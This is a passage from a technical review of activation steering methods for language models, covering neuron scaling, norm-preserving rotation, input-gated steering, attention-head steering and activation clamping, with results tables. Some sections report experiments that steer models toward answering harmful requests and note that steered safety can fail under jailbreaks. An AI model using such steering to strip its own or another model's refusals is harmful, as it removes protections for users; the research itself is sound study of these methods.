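| False answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 0.8 (−0.1) | 12.0 (−1.5) |
| False answers, Qwen3-4B | 32.5 | 29.8 (+0.1) | 28.8 (−1.3) |

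Each of the three ability tests had about 550 questions, so changes of a point or less may be chance. The damage is clearest for Llama-3-8B, which lost 3.6 points. CANS barely reduced Qwen's false answers, and no other method did much better.

A control experiment shows the benefit of weighing gains against damage. It ignored F and scaled the 8,000 neurons with the largest gradients by a single factor. This cut harmful replies in Llama-3-8B to 1.25%, about as far as CANS did, but general ability fell by 8.6 points. Another method, AurA, cut harmful replies to zero, but general ability fell from 68.9% to 12.3%, and a model this damaged would pass almost any safety test.

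Setting 68 hallucination neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to zero, using the method of Gao and colleagues, cut false answers to 0.25% but lowered general ability by 17.4 points. In earlier tests on trivia and other factual questions, zeroing such neurons had not reduced errors. The difference may come partly from the measure, since Wu and colleagues scored only whether an answer was truthful. One of the replies they trained CANS to promote was "I don't know", so some of the improvement may come from the model committing to an answer less often. They also tested harmful requests only in their direct form. In other studies, steered models stayed safe on direct requests but not on jailbreaks, so the low rates here are weak evidence of how the model would respond to attacks.

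### Where the approximation fails

Both of CANS's estimates are reliable only near s = 1. Wu and colleagues checked them by scaling groups of 8,000 neurons by 0.5, and almost all predictions were within 20% of the measured values. But at the largest budgets, the formula's scaling factors for some neurons in Qwen3-4B differed from 1 by up to 20.6 for safety and 42.3 for toxicity. Clipping to the cap changed the factors of at most 0.35% of neurons in any setting.

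The predicted gain must be wrong for large enough changes, because a probability can't exceed 100%. A word with a probability of 10% has a log probability of −2.3, which can rise by at most 2.3. In the two-neuron example, a budget of 2 doubles both changes, and the predicted gain is 4.5. That would raise a probability of 10% to almost 900%.

The damage estimate also leaves out interactions between neurons, because it uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Suppose two neurons have the same effect on the output and each has F = 1. Raising both factors by Δ has the same effect as raising one of them by 2Δ, so the damage is ½ · (2Δ)² = 2Δ². The formula instead adds ½Δ² twice and gets Δ², half the real damage. With 100 such neurons, the estimate would be 100 times too small. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

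### Rotating the state instead of lengthening it

Adding a steering vector to the residual stream also increases the stream's norm. The next normalization removes the increase from that layer's input, but the skip connection carries it forward, so the outputs of later layers have less relative effect. Norm-preserving methods avoid this by rotating the state towards the target direction without changing its norm. They set γ, the cosine between the state and the target direction, to the same value for every token.

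If h is the original state and d the target direction, both scaled to length 1, the simplest rotation gives

x = γ·d + √(1 − γ²)·u

where u is the part of h at right angles to d, scaled to length 1. Researchers call this method Slerp, short for spherical linear interpolation.

Many other states have the same length and the same alignment with d. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the one that least disturbs everything else. Their method, COAST, minimises

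damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of h·hᵀ over ordinary text. This matrix records which directions the model uses heavily and which coordinates tend to rise and fall together. COAST starts at the Slerp state and takes small downhill steps on this cost, keeping the length and alignment fixed. With small enough steps, the search approaches the best possible state.

Suppose h = (0, 1, 0), d = (1, 0, 0) and γ = 0.6. Slerp gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). Let Σ have ones on its diagonal and 0.8 between coordinates 1 and 3, so the two usually rise together and some feature probably depends on both. Raising coordinate 1 alone disturbs that feature. COAST compensates by lowering coordinate 3, giving about (0.6, 0.72, −0.35). This reduces the damage from 0.40 to 0.23 with the same alignment to the target. If Σ weights all directions equally, COAST and Slerp give the same answer.

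Nguyen and colleagues steered four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters towards answering harmful requests and measured accuracy on 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. COAST reached a success rate up to 30% higher than Angular Steering, another rotation method. At the same success rate, it kept up to 20% more accuracy than adding the vector did.

Its advantage over Slerp was much smaller. The table shows averages over all steering strengths.

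| Model | Harmful requests answered, Slerp / COAST (%) | Benchmark accuracy, Slerp / COAST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 / 52.1 | 66.0 / 65.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 / 54.8 | 60.1 / 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 / 6.9 | 71.4 / 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3 / 19.5 | 71.9 / 72.2 |

With 600 questions, accuracy differences of 0.3 points are too small to be meaningful. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the rotation, which Slerp provides without Σ. In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between the damage score and accuracy was below −0.9, but a stronger push both raises the damage and lowers accuracy, so many other measures of strength would probably correlate with accuracy as well.

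COAST slowed the models by 0.9% to 4% compared with no steering. It also needs a separate Σ for each steered layer, and each Σ has about 17 million entries when the stream is 4,096 numbers wide. Removing the sharp directions from a steering vector also uses geometric information, but the researcher does it only once, before the model runs.

### Letting the strength depend on the input

A constant coefficient steers all text equally hard, including text that doesn't need steering. The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues implies that the best coefficient also differs between prompts. Morise found that steering at a single token had little effect on the model's internal state at the next one. Steering therefore has to be applied at every new token, and its strength can differ for each.

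Scaling a neuron already adapts in a crude way, since it adds nothing where the activation is zero. For steering vectors and similar methods, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that a small classifier computes for each token:

new state = (1 − gate) · original state + gate · steered state

Gating changes the steered state from h + α·v to h + gate·α·v. With α = 2, a token with a gate of 0.95 gets an effective coefficient of 1.9, and one with a gate of 0.05 gets 0.1.

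Each steered layer has its own classifier. For the toxicity gate, the researchers trained each classifier to separate 32 toxic sentences from 32 neutral ones. They used the average activation of each sentence because the individual tokens were not labelled. Before training, they reduced the activations to five dimensions to keep the classifier from memorising so few examples.

They then compared gated and ungated steering at the strength that cut toxicity most while perplexity rose by no more than 5% and MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 3%. This is the search with a quality limit, and they used the same limit for every method. The table shows the toxicity of the replies, in percent.

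| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference of averages | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| The same, with the gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS, a trained method | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| The same, with the gate | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

The gate helped in every pairing because it left ordinary text largely unchanged, which allowed a larger coefficient on toxic text. In a demonstration that used bananas as a stand-in for toxic content, ungated steering at a strength of 1 turned an unrelated fairy tale into programming code or a passage about an ancient Chinese text. With the gate, the fairy tale stayed close to its unsteered version even at a strength of 2.

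The method adds little computation, but it needs a third set of examples and a classifier that can separate the two kinds of text. If the classifier can't, its output stays around 0.5 and all text gets roughly the same steering again. A classifier trained on plain examples could also miss harmful requests inside jailbreaks, whose activations lay close to those of harmless requests in Goyal and Daumé's plot.

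### Steering a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues attribute the loss of coherence to steering the whole residual stream, so they looked for the parts of the model that produce a trait such as humour and steered those instead.

They computed the difference between the average states with and without the trait before and after each layer's parts. In Qwen2.5-7B, this direction changed gradually through the early layers, shifted sharply after the attention part of layer 20 and then stayed nearly constant. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same shift at layer 14. Each attention head in that layer then received a score:

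head's score = (head's contribution to the trait direction) · (trait direction of the whole attention output)

In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six traits. Setting the high-scoring heads to zero in Qwen sharply reduced a trait requested in the system prompt, while coherence and MMLU accuracy held steady. Removing random heads did not reduce the trait.

To compare places to steer, the researchers calculated the average trait score, from 0 to 100, that each place could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, the results were:

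| Where the vector acts | Trait score |
|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feed-forward block | 17.8 |
| Residual stream after the attention part | 29.6 |
| Output of the whole attention part | 28.9 |
| The three heads | 60.7 |

Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama, with each trait both amplified and suppressed. All three exceptions on Llama involved amplifying evil, sycophancy or hallucination, where steering the residual stream after attention worked better. Steering the residual stream also sometimes reduced MMLU accuracy less when the target was a harmful trait. Izawa and colleagues infer that harmful behaviour depends on more of the model than style does.

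A researcher has to find the heads again for each model, and in larger models they may be spread across several attention layers, as they were in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The evidence concerns personality and style, so a behaviour that depends on feed-forward neurons may have no equivalent heads. Izawa and colleagues expect steering at selected heads to combine well with rotation and input-dependent strength, but they did not test this.

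### Keeping activations in their normal range

A researcher can also limit the activation itself. With a normal range from low to high, the scaled activation becomes

a′ = min(max(s·a, low), high)

Suppose a neuron's activation normally stays between −1 and 4 and is currently 2. A factor of 8.5 would raise it to 17, but clamping to that range stops it at 4, so the dose (the change in activation) falls from 15 to 2. Clipping in CANS limits the factor instead, so a factor of 1.75 can still raise an activation from 4 to 7, outside the range.

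A range clamp weakens the intervention's effect. If a behaviour changes only at a dose of 15, the clamped neuron can't be used to control it. Even with the clamp, the combination of values can be unnatural. Liu and Chen's test for hidden pathways shows that range clamps can help with diagnosis, but whether they protect generated text is unproven.

### When prompting or fine-tuning does better

In early 2025, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of making two Gemma 2 models express 500 concepts. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency, and the researchers combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero. The simpler methods, prompting and fine-tuning, came first and second. They were clearly ahead of the steering methods, except for one with a trained direction, which came close.

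The 2026 results are more evenly split between steering and prompting. Some of the steering methods Yang and colleagues tested make a model express a concept more strongly than a prompt does, but they cause more side effects. In Morise's experiment, steering worked better than the instruction on most kinds of question in Gemma. In Llama the results were mixed, and the instruction worked clearly better on questions about causes, by 86% to 44%.

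An instruction is therefore the sensible first choice when the behaviour is easy to describe, since it needs no access to the model's internals and usually leaves the text fluent. Steering is worth trying when the model misinterprets the instruction, as Gemma did with questions about scope, or when the effect has to last through a long prompt, as it did with Park and colleagues' investment neuron.

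CANS did better overall than fine-tuning in the October 2026 comparison, but the test put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues trained small add-on matrices on 108 to 500 examples, with one learning rate. They stopped training when the model fell below CANS in general ability, beat it on the target behaviour, or had made 30 passes through the data. On harmful requests, Qwen's general ability was still higher than under CANS when training ended, so more training might have reduced harmful replies further. On false answers, the fine-tuned Qwen made slightly fewer errors than Qwen with CANS, but lost 1.3 points of general ability.

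Fine-tuning suits a fixed target with plenty of good examples, especially if the behaviour has no identifiable words for a method like CANS to mark. CANS is quicker to adjust, since a new budget requires only a new set of factors. It also preserved more of Llama-3.1-8B's general ability than repeated fine-tuning did when each method was applied to false answers, then toxicity, then harmful requests.
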